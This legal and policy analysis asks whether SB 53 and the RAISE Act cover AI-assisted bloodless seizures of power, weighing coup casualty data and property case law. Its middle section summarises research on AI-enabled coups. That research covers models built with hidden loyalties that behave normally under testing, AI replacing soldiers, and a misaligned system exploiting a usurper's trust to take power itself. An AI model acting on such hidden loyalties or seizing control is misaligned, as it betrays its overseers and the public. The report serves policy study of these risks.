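# Casualty and dollar thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and seizures of power without bloodshed

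## The two laws and what a bloodless seizure of power is

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws about the most powerful AI models and the companies that build them. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to assess and report "catastrophic risk", which they define in nearly identical words. It is roughly the risk that a model will help cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, through a single incident of a kind the laws list.

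Neither statute has a measure for the loss of self-government. If a model could help someone end an elected government without hurting anybody, its developer usually has no catastrophic risk to manage under the definition, however lasting the change. The developer would have one if the same model could help someone seriously injure fifty-one people with a chemical weapon.

California's legislators stated their concerns in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", but do not refer to people using AI to take over a state.

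### Who the laws cover

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later work on the model such as fine-tuning. Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on broad data.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent counts as large. Most of the duties fall on large developers. The main one is to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the firm assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

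The two laws differ slightly in scope. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. California's has no such geographic limit and so may reach developers elsewhere, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The text of the rewritten act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a "person" with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization" or group of persons acting in concert. Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would seem to fall outside the New York law. Officeholders are among the people best placed to seize power, so this limits the law's coverage, though only slightly while private companies build the leading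 models.

### Regulators and dates

In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, they send them to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The new office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It got its first full-time hire only in September 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday).

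The attorneys general of the two states enforce the laws in court. New York's, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A disaster agency and a financial regulator are well suited to a law with casualty and dollar thresholds, but neither deals mainly with elections or constitutional order.

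California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and it took effect about three months later. New York took longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that this came a week after President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws. As signed, the act would have taken effect after ninety days, on 19 March 2026, a date some older summaries still give.

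The RAISE Act never took effect in its original form. In March 2026 New York repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article also adopted California's revenue threshold, whereas the earlier version had identified large developers by computing power. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by the day the law takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

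Illinois has enacted a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second New York act with independent, state-licensed audits and possible limits on computing power.

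### The shared definition of catastrophic risk

Both statutes begin with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a specified amount of harm. Because this language covers use as well as deployment, a company that keeps a model to itself can still create a catastrophic risk by running it internally.

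The rest of the definition has four parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

| Part | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome test | Death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people (the casualty test), or "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property" (the property test) |
| Single incident | The harm must be "arising from a single incident" that involves a frontier model |
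| Listed conduct | In that incident the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user |
| Exclusions | The risk must not come from information already public in similar form, from "lawful activity of the federal government", or from harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

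To meet the definition, an incident must pass the outcome test and involve at least one kind of listed conduct. Meeting either the casualty test or the property test is enough to pass the outcome test. An incident with a hundred deaths falls outside the definition if the model did none of the listed things, and so does a model's escape from its developer's control if the foreseeable damage is small.

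The definition does not refer to elections, constitutions or the transfer of office. It refers to a government only in its exclusion for lawful federal activity.

### Coups, self-coups and election subversion

A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a government unlawfully. It can take several forms, and the form affects who can attempt it and what help they would need.

In a coup, a group that does not hold the top office removes the people who do. The group usually comes from inside the state, most often from the army. On 19 September 2006, while Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, the army moved tanks into Bangkok and took over the government. No unit resisted, and the takeover killed nobody.

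In a self-coup, someone already in office unlawfully removes the limits on that office. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, elected in 1990, announced on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and suspending parts of the constitution. Soldiers closed the legislature and the courts. Few people, if any, died in the operation, and Fujimori stayed in power until 2000.

Election subversion keeps the appearance of a vote but unlawfully changes the outcome, by falsifying the count, blocking its certification or refusing to leave office after losing. Ukraine's presidential run-off of November 2004 is a well-documented attempt. Officials declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner, crowds filled the centre of Kyiv for weeks, and the Supreme Court annulled the result after finding systematic violations. Viktor Yushchenko won the repeat vote in December. Hardly anyone was hurt in the dispute over the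 count, although Yushchenko had survived a dioxin poisoning during the campaign.

Many coups kill no one. In this report, a seizure of power is bloodless if it kills or seriously injures no more than fifty people. The word is slightly misleading, because a takeover that killed forty people would still qualify, but this definition matches the casualty threshold in the two laws.

The word "unlawful" also excludes some ways of concentrating power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, lists many ways in which power might concentrate. Some are military power grabs, but others would break no law in themselves. For example, a country or company with a temporary lead could buy up scarce minerals and good sites for power generation, file patents on an enormous scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its own favour.

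*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, adds an unintentional route, in which governments gradually lose control as they come to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic work. These outcomes might be as bad as a coup and harder to reverse, but they are not seizures of power in the sense used here. They would also be harder to write into a statute than a coup, a self-coup or a stolen election, which break existing rules and so give a regulator an illegal act to point to.

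### How AI could make a seizure of power easier

A would-be ruler has always needed other people to drive the tanks, guard the broadcasters, and then run the ministries and collect taxes. These people can refuse, and their refusal has stopped takeovers that looked well under way.

In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building past police and soldiers, many of whom were slow to carry out their orders. Within hours, 190 members voted to end the decree, and nobody died.

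The most developed account of how AI could weaken this check is *AI-enabled coups*, a paper that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 with Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI systems more capable than people across a broad range of work could allow a very small group, perhaps even one person, to take over a state, including an established democracy. They describe three changes that would make this possible.

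The most basic is replacement. If AI systems take over the jobs of soldiers and officials and obey one leader, that leader no longer needs to win anybody over. In South Korea the president's orders had to pass through commanders and then through individual soldiers outside a parliament. A force made up largely of machines may have no comparable person who could hesitate. Replacement favours people who already hold office, and so fits the self-coup best, because they decide what the army and the civil service buy and whose instructions the systems follow.

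Hidden loyalty is different because the people who deploy the system do not know whom it serves. The leaders of an AI project could build a model that behaves normally under testing but acts for them at a critical moment. If the armed forces then relied on that model, its builders could turn the state's own equipment against the state without holding any public office. Because the loyalty would be built into the model, the builders would not have to recruit officers one at a time and risk betrayal with each approach, as an ordinary conspirator does.

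The remaining change is exclusive access. A few senior people at a company or in a government might have access to a far better AI system than anyone else. If it were superhuman at strategy, persuasion, cyber operations or weapons design, they could build an advantage over rivals, courts and regulators before attempting anything illegal. Such persuasion and planning, which don't involve using weapons when power is seized, would be useful for subverting an election as well as for a coup.

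These are forecasts. Nobody has carried out a coup like the one the paper describes, and the argument rests on a reading of why past coups succeeded or failed and on assumptions about how far governments will hand over force and administration to machines. The reading of past coups is fairly well supported. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with Davidson, begins with coups that use no AI. The assumptions about machines are much less certain. An army that kept humans in its chain of command, or bought its systems from several independent suppliers, would keep much of the old protection against coups.

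*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published the same month, made a similar argument about companies. It argued that a small group using highly advanced AI could do what once took many human conspirators, and that firms may acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. On this view, the risk begins inside the company, possibly before the public has seen the model.

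*AI Integrity* (2026) focuses on hidden loyalties and defenses against them. It ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks on AI models to carry out, much harder than simply making a model less reliable, which is some reason not to treat them as an immediate danger. It also argues that a sudden jump in capability could expose company executives to "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to corrupt their own systems.

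The paper cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. These cases show that executives with too little oversight can deceive regulators for years. They are much weaker evidence that executives would try to take over a government, a different crime with different risks for the person attempting it.

The same paper raises a problem for any law in this area, which is where to draw the line between a company's legitimate editorial choices and enforced loyalty. Every developer shapes how its model talks about politics and about the developer itself. A test for hidden loyalty has to distinguish models shaped in this way from models that would break the law for their makers, a line that human organisations already blur.

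A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that a person who tries to seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its user's, to take power for itself. The commenter's reasoning was that the person has to trust the AI with the job and cannot easily use human staff to supervise it at the same time.

If that is right, a human coup and a loss of control over AI are less separate than they look. This matters for the two statutes because they already list a model evading its developer or user as conduct of concern, but a model that faithfully carries out a usurper's orders is not evading anyone.

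Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's paper recommends fairly conventional remedies. AI developers should set and enforce rules against using models for coups, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties instead of a few insiders. Governments should oversee the leading AI projects more closely and avoid depending on a single supplier for critical systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require large frontier developers to publish safety procedures, describe how they use outside assessors and account for the internal use of their models. But those duties concern catastrophic risk as the statutes define it, so a developer can meet them without considering whether its model would help with a bloodless coup.

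## The casualty test: more than fifty people killed or seriously injured

To apply the casualty test, a developer must judge how likely its model is to help kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither law defines "foreseeable", "material" or "serious injury". Lawyers will probably borrow meanings from older California and New York law, although neither act requires courts to use them.

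### Foreseeable, material, and "materially contribute"

Foreseeability is a familiar idea in negligence cases. In Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone (1983), a car hit a man standing in a telephone booth near a road. California's Supreme Court held that a harm can be foreseeable without being probable, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take the danger into account. New York's highest court ruled similarly in Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting (1980), after a driver had a seizure and crashed into a street excavation. The contractor could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the accident would happen, and the driver's part in it did not excuse the contractor.

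On this approach, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it never foresaw which general would attempt a coup. But a court might well treat a general-purpose model differently from a booth beside a road or a hole in a street, which are specific, nearby dangers. The model is much further removed from any particular seizure of power.

"Material" has a longer history in fraud and securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important to a decision. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a case about merger talks that might have failed, the US Supreme Court's test for materiality weighed the probability of the event against its size. Under that test, even a small chance that AI causes a very deadly event could be material. Neither state set a minimum probability, such as one in a hundred or more likely than not.

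The words "materially contribute" probably require only a fairly weak causal link. In an asbestos case, Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), California's Supreme Court required only that a cause be more than negligible or theoretical. By that standard, a model that plotters use to map the garrisons, choose when to act and draft the orders has contributed materially even if soldiers do all the shooting, but a model that only corrects the grammar of their proclamation has not.

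The outcome is less clear if the plotters also have a competent staff officer who would have produced the same plan. The developer would argue that its model made no difference. The version of New York's act published by the New York State Senate expressly leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm.

### Counting the dead and the injured

The test is most naturally read as adding deaths and serious injuries together, so an event that kills thirty people and seriously injures twenty-one others would meet it. The phrase could also be read as requiring either fifty-one deaths or fifty-one serious injuries, but that would exclude an event with fifty of each, which can hardly be what the legislators wanted. The test does not limit where the victims are or which side they are on, so soldiers and plotters count.

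Summaries of the law often leave out the injured. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), for example, gives the threshold as more than fifty deaths. The omission matters for coups, because street fighting usually wounds more people than it kills.

How many of the wounded count depends on what "serious" means, and older statutes differ.

| Existing law | Its term | What qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
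| California Penal Code, on battery | Serious bodily injury | A serious impairment of physical condition, including concussion, loss of consciousness, a broken bone or a wound that needs extensive stitching |
| California Labor Code, on workplace accidents | Serious injury or illness | Inpatient hospital care for more than observation or tests, an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement |
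| New York Penal Law | Serious physical injury | An injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or causes lasting disfigurement, lasting ill health or lasting loss of an organ's function |
| New York Insurance Law, on car accidents | Serious injury | Among other things, any fracture, significant disfigurement, or an injury that prevents most normal activities for 90 of the first 180 days |

Suppose riot police clear a square with batons and leave sixty people with broken arms and concussions, all of whom recover within weeks. All sixty would probably count as seriously injured under California's battery law, but few might under New York's Penal Law, so whether the event meets the casualty test could depend on which definition a court borrows. There is a modest reason to expect the broader meaning in New York, because its Insurance Law uses the exact phrase "serious injury" and the Department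 of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already supervises insurers.

It is also unclear whether psychological injury counts. Both acts refer elsewhere to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", but the casualty test doesn't specify bodily or physical injury. Courts often presume that legislators who change their wording mean something different, so severe trauma might qualify. But injury appears directly after "death" and shortly before property damage, which suggests bodily harm, and this narrower reading seems more likely. The answer would affect whether the test counts people who are held in secret detention for months and released without lasting physical marks.

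### Harms that count for nothing

Much of what a seizure of power does to people adds nothing to the total:

- Unlawful detention. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government arrested more than 50,000 people, according to Pew Research Center (2017). The fighting itself killed more than two hundred, so the coup would pass the casualty test anyway, but the arrests alone would not.
- Lost votes. The false count in Ukraine in 2004 would have cancelled the choice of millions of people. For the casualty test, a million stolen ballots count the same as one.
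- Removal from office. Peru's entire Congress lost its seats in 1992.
- Censorship. South Korea's martial law decree of December 2024 placed all news media under military control.
- Intimidation. An official who certifies a false result because of a threat to her family has suffered no injury if nobody carries out the threat.

These harms can count toward the threshold when they involve violence, for example if guards beat detainees and seriously injure them. The test also doesn't measure how long the new regime lasts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation using data from 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who extend their rule through self-coups tend to stay in power longer than leaders installed by coups.

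### A risk judged beforehand

A bloodless seizure of power can still meet the casualty test, because the definition concerns risk, which a developer has to judge before anyone knows the result. A plan to send armed troops into a parliament may carry a foreseeable risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, even if the troops never fire.

South Korea's night of martial law shows that an attempt to seize power can threaten a democracy without killing anyone. President Yoon mobilised elite military units to occupy key institutions, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the attempt looked clumsy at first but came close to ending the country's democracy.

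Koreans also remembered May 1980, when soldiers killed around 200 civilians in the city of Gwangju while suppressing protests against military rule. According to the political scientist Aurel Croissant, leaders who stage self-coups often need force or the threat of it (Michigan Public, 2025). Someone assessing Yoon's plan on 2 December could not reasonably have ruled out mass casualties.

Conversely, if a takeover that everyone reasonably expected to be peaceful ends in a massacre, the deaths do not prove that the risk was foreseeable.

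Actual harm matters elsewhere in the laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents, one kind of which is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If a plan carried a real risk of fifty-one casualties but only three people died, it is unclear whether that risk materialized. The better reading is probably that it did not, because the harm that made the risk catastrophic never occurred.

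In practice the developer makes the first judgement, because under the text in AGORA a large developer defines its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A company could point to the bloodier coups as a reason to include coups, or to Thailand's bloodless coup in 2006 as a reason to leave them out. Historical death counts are the obvious way to choose between these positions.

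### How many people coups kill

Most coups kill few people or none. In *Will there be blood* (2019), Erica De Bruin compiled deaths for 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that slightly more than half killed no one.

De Bruin also found that coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships, which she attributes partly to military rulers being better at estimating whether a coup will succeed. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups were no more violent against rulers who balanced their armies with rival forces.

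Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* is a useful source for the share of coups with more than fifty deaths, rather than the share with none. It lists coups by country, with a death toll for most of them, and includes a few entries from 2005. Excluding plots that were never attempted, it contains 206 successful or failed coups. Of these, 155 have a death toll, and they divide as follows.

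| Deaths | All coups with a figure | Successful | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79 (51%) | 33 (60%) | 46 (46%) |
| 1 to 50 | 59 (38%) | 15 (27%) | 44 (44%) |
| More than 50 | 17 (11%) | 7 (13%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 155 | 55 | 100 |

In the African list, 51% of coups caused no deaths. This agrees well with De Bruin's global result, which is some reassurance about the list. About one coup in nine killed more than fifty people. The median death toll among those seventeen coups was 400, so coups that pass the threshold usually do so by a wide margin.

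The 11% could be too high or too low, because fifty-one coups have no death figure, and there were reports of some casualties in eighteen of them. The share falls to 8% if none of the fifty-one killed more than fifty people, and rises if several did. The list also leaves out injuries, and a coup with ten dead and forty-one seriously injured would pass the casualty test. The share of coups that would pass is therefore probably higher than 11%, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

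The sample also covers only one continent, mostly in the decades after independence, and many of the governments under attack were military regimes. There have been too few coups in rich democracies with professional armies to say whether one would be less bloody, or much bloodier if large crowds resisted.

Larger coup datasets do not fill the gap in casualty figures. The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The center's description of the data covers the outcome, the type of plotter and what happened to the deposed leader, but not a death toll. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep another global list, which is a good source for how often coups happen and succeed. They updated it in August 2026 to add an attempt in Niger.

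The definition of a coup also matters, because a list restricted to forceful seizures will contain fewer bloodless ones. Powell and Thyne (2011) found that some earlier datasets required force or the threat of it, while another counted coups with negligible violence. Their own definition covers illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the executive, and does not require violence.

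### Deaths during a coup and deaths after it

Some of the largest numbers in the African list include deaths from wider violence. The 150,000 for Burundi in October 1993 clearly includes the ethnic massacres that followed the president's murder, and the 5,000 for Chad in 1990 includes deaths from a rebel war. Removing these two and Burundi's 1996 coup, with its 6,000 deaths, leaves 14 coups above fifty deaths out of 152, or 9%.

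The global version of the list counts people killed during the coup or as a direct result of it, as well as ousted leaders and plotters who were executed (Marshall and Marshall 2016, *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*). This rule is reasonable for historians, but coders must use a lot of judgement to decide which deaths are a "direct result".

Repression after a seizure of power can kill far more people than the seizure itself. In South Korea, a few people died when General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army in December 1979. The killings in Gwangju came five months later, after he had extended martial law to the whole country. Aaskoven and Bjørnskov's *Repression after Coups*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, found that overthrowing left-wing governments led to even more repression than other coups did. They argue that such governments often have allied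 organisations that can mobilise large numbers of people, so the new rulers repress more heavily.

A developer could foresee much of the repression that follows a takeover, but it may not count toward the threshold. All the casualties must arise from a single incident, and a year of arrests and shootings is difficult to describe as one. A cautious estimate should therefore use deaths during the takeover and treat later repression as an argument for a higher figure.

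### Self-coups and stolen elections

The data on seizures of power by people already in office are much more limited. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) identifies 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 events that did not fully meet the criteria. The dataset covers their perpetrators, targets, dates and methods. The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup* describes a narrower list of 46 since 1945, all by democratically elected leaders. Neither description mentions deaths. Marshall and Marshall list 35 cases of rulers subverting their own constitutions, including Fujimori's, but give no death tolls for them.

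Some events also fit more than one category. Marshall's African list records Senegal's crisis of December 1962 as a failed coup by the prime minister, with no deaths. The global codebook lists a subversion of the constitution by the president in the same month.

The 11% figure doesn't apply to self-coups. Someone who already commands the police has less need to fight for the presidential palace, which suggests fewer deaths during the takeover itself. The danger then comes later, when the public responds. South Korea's presidential election of March 1960, which the opposition called fraudulent, led to a student march in April at which police shot down 125 students, according to the same codebook. The army took power the following year without bloodshed, so by casualties alone the disputed election was the worse event.

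No comparable dataset gives deaths for stolen elections. A developer would have to reason from individual cases, and the risk would depend heavily on whether people were likely to protest and whether the police were likely to shoot.

### Is one chance in nine material?

If a developer learns only that an army faction is using its model to plan a coup, it can start from the African figure and estimate an 11% chance of more than fifty deaths. The case for calling this risk material is strong. A harm can be foreseeable without being probable, coups that kill more than fifty people typically kill hundreds, and the 11% leaves out serious injuries, which also count toward the threshold.

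The developer's best reply is that most coups cause far fewer casualties than the threshold, and that a figure from postcolonial Africa is weak evidence about this country and this faction. Those points justify looking for better evidence, but they don't make the risk immaterial, especially since the missing facts could just as easily raise the estimate.

The answer is less clear for a developer assessing a new model before release, when it knows of no plot. Suppose, for illustration, that it believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will rely on the model in a coup attempt over the next year. Multiplying by 11% gives a chance of about 1 in 9,000 that the model will contribute to a coup with more than fifty deaths, and using the lower share of 8% gives about 1 in 12,000.

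A company could reasonably call that immaterial. Someone who disagrees would answer that developers already take seriously some very unlikely ways a model could help make a biological weapon. The comparison has some force, but a pandemic could kill millions, so weighing each risk's probability against its size could give different answers. Most of the disagreement would be about the 1 in 1,000 figure, for which there is no historical record.

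AI could also change the 11%. De Bruin's finding about senior officers suggests that well-placed, well-organised plotters kill fewer people. A model that helped a faction neutralise its opponents before they could react might reduce the expected number of deaths. Under the casualty test, a model that gives excellent help to a coup would then count as less dangerous than one that gives mediocre help, even though the first is more likely to end the elected government.

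AI could also increase casualties, since armed machines might fire on a crowd where South Korea's soldiers held back. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the plotters use AI mainly for planning or also for force. A developer whose model only does the planning can more plausibly argue that the risk of more than fifty casualties is small.

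## The property test: more than one billion dollars in damage or loss

A takeover that hurts nobody can still meet the outcome test if it causes more than a billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property". Most bloodless takeovers break very little, so whether they meet the test depends on what counts as property besides physical things.

Both legislatures defined property as "tangible or intangible property", which covers assets such as patents, trade secrets and debts as well as land, buildings and equipment. Neither legislature specified who must own the property or where it must be, so government assets count too. "Loss" presumably includes theft as well as destruction, since theft is among the listed crimes and usually leaves the stolen property intact.

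The casualty and property tests do not add together. A seizure of power that seriously injured exactly fifty people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither. The dollar figure is not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, a billion dollars in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so the property test will slowly become easier to meet.

### Falling share prices

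Both laws exclude "loss of value of equity", meaning a fall in the value of ownership stakes in companies, usually shares. Without this exclusion, trivial events could cross the threshold, since a company worth $1 trillion loses more than $1 billion in value whenever its shares fall by slightly over 0.1%.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the equity rule among the exemptions added to address opponents' concerns, but later calls it a clarification. If it was a clarification, legislators thought that falling prices never counted as damage to property, so a slump in other assets, such as bonds or houses, wouldn't count either. If it was an exemption, those losses might count, because legislators exempted only equity. The first reading is more natural, since a fall in a house's price doesn't damage the house.

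The rule excludes losses in share value, which are often the most visible cost of a seizure of power. After the martial law decree of December 2024, South Korean shares lost about 144 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, in four trading days. None of that loss would count, although it was about a hundred times the threshold.

Share prices would be a poor measure of a coup's damage anyway, because investors sometimes welcome a coup. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu, 2011) examined US-backed coups against governments that had nationalised foreign companies. After American officials secretly authorised a coup, the shares of a fully nationalised company rose by an average of 9% over four days, after adjusting for market movements.

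The rule excludes a fall in the value of shares, but not the taking of shares. If a new regime confiscates a company, its owners lose property. General Juan Velasco took power in Peru without bloodshed in October 1968, and six days later his troops occupied the oilfields and refinery of the International Petroleum Company, a largely American-owned firm. Those assets were worth far less than a billion dollars, but a similar seizure today could meet the threshold.

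A developer might cite the heading of New York's rule, "Loss of equity", to argue for a wider exclusion. The sentence under the heading is narrower, and courts usually give a rule's text more weight than its heading.

### Is public office property?

The main reason to fear a seizure of power is usually the loss of an elected government rather than the loss of money. Losing an elected government might count under the property test if an office or a vote were property.

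The leading American case on public office came from a disputed election in Kentucky. In November 1899 the official returns for governor gave William Taylor, a Republican, 193,714 votes and William Goebel, a Democrat, 191,331. Taylor took office in December, and Goebel challenged the result before the state legislature, which had the power to decide such contests. On 30 January 1900 a gunman shot Goebel outside the capitol. A legislative board reported the same day that Goebel had won, and the legislature declared him governor. He died on 3 February, and his running mate, J. C. W. Beckham, claimed the office.

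Taylor argued that Kentucky had violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects "life, liberty, or property", by taking his office without due process of law. In Taylor v. Beckham (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case. Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that public offices are "mere agencies or trusts, and not property as such". He added that an officeholder does not own the salary in advance either, because it is payment for work actually done.

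Taylor also argued that the legislature had deprived Kentucky's people of their right to choose a governor. The Court turned away this claim as well as his claim as an officeholder, saying that enforcing the Constitution's guarantee of republican government was a job for the political branches.

Three justices dissented. David Brewer, joined by Henry Brown, thought that a salaried office is property when the only question is which of two people should have it. John Marshall Harlan objected that the majority's rule would let a state take an office from its holder by any means without breaching the amendment. Removing the rightful winner illegally, he wrote, was "an injury both to him and to the people". His objection applies well to a coup, because under the majority's rule a governor whom soldiers had forced from the capitol would have no property claim.

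Even under Brewer's view, a coup would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold if the value of an office is its salary. The president earns $400,000 a year and most members of Congress earn $174,000. Salaries for full terms of the president, all 435 representatives and all 100 senators would total about $257 million.

The question of whether an office is property came up again in August 2025, when President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. A district judge found that she probably had a property right in her position, and two appeals judges agreed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court kept her in office for the time being because the president had not given her the notice and chance to respond that the Federal Reserve Act required. The majority did not decide whether the office was her property. Justice Clarence Thomas,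 dissenting, relied on *Taylor* to argue that it was not.

Later cases gave the lower-court judges some support. Since Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), courts have treated a government job as property if the law gives its holder a secure claim to keep it, for example by forbidding dismissal without cause. This protects career officials better than elected ones, and new rulers often purge career officials. Turkey dismissed more than 100,000 public employees after the failed coup of 2016. If 11,000 career officials earning $100,000 a year were dismissed, they would lose $1.1 billion in pay within a year.

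That would be enough if the lost pay counted, but it probably doesn't. The job cases are about who is entitled to a hearing before dismissal, and to count the pay, a court would have to apply their definition of property to a law about catastrophic harm.

### Is an honest election property?

Federal fraud cases come closer to election subversion. The mail and wire fraud statutes punish schemes to obtain "money or property" by deceit, but for decades lower courts also used them to protect rights that had little to do with property, including citizens' right to an honest election.

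The Supreme Court ended this in McNally v. United States (1987). Kentucky officials had steered commissions on the state's insurance to agencies they favoured, including one they secretly controlled. Prosecutors said this had cheated citizens of their right to honest government, but the Court held that the mail fraud statute protected only property. Congress responded by restoring the right to "honest services", but not the right to an honest election.

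In Cleveland v. United States (2000), the defendants lied to get Louisiana licences for video poker machines. The Court held that a licence the state has not yet issued is not the state's property, because deciding who gets one is regulation. By analogy, the power to govern is not property, even if someone obtains it by fraud.

In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a contractor had helped rig the bidding for a $750 million development in Buffalo, New York. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the nonprofit running the programme of information it needed to make spending decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this theory because the fraud statutes protect only traditional kinds of property, and such information is not one of them. The opinion also lists the right to an honest election among the interests that courts had protected before *McNally*.

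Under these cases, someone who steals an election by deceit has not taken any property. But neither these cases nor Taylor, which was about the Fourteenth Amendment, interprets SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The fraud decisions also rest partly on the justices' reluctance to let federal prosecutors police state government, a concern that does not arise when a state court applies its own state's law.

State law probably leads to the same answer, though. New York's General Construction Law, which supplies default meanings for the state's statutes, treats personal property as including money, legal claims to payment and anything else, apart from land, that a person can own. California's Civil Code describes ownership as the right to possess and use a thing to the exclusion of others. In Kremen v. Cohen (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law found that a stolen internet domain name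 qualified as property because the interest was precisely defined, someone could control it exclusively, and the claimant had a legitimate claim to that exclusive control.

The property test counts only dollars, and a vote has no market price because nobody can lawfully sell it. A judge might treat votes as property, since only the voter may cast them, but would still have to value them in dollars to decide whether the loss exceeded one billion.

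The word "intangible" in the two laws doesn't solve this problem. Intangible property still has an owner, who can usually use it, license it or sell it. In Carpenter v. United States, decided later in 1987 than McNally, the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property. A citizen's interest in an honest vote count is also intangible, but it is a right to fair treatment by the state rather than property.

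### Public money, databases and state companies

A better argument for counting a bloodless takeover is that whoever seizes a government also gains control of what it owns. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, or a billion dollars in less than two hours. In Pasquantino v. United States (2005), a case about smuggling liquor into Canada, the Supreme Court even treated a government's uncollected taxes as its property. Government databases resemble the information in Carpenter, and shares in a state oil company are property on any view.

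The closing provisions of SB 53, in AGORA's text, also provide that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A California judge who was unsure whether something counted as lost property would therefore have a reason to count it. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no such instruction, although New York courts often read protective statutes generously anyway.

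At its broadest, the argument is that a usurper is not the lawful government and so has taken everything the state owns. Nearly every successful national coup would then meet the property test, whatever the plotters did with the assets.

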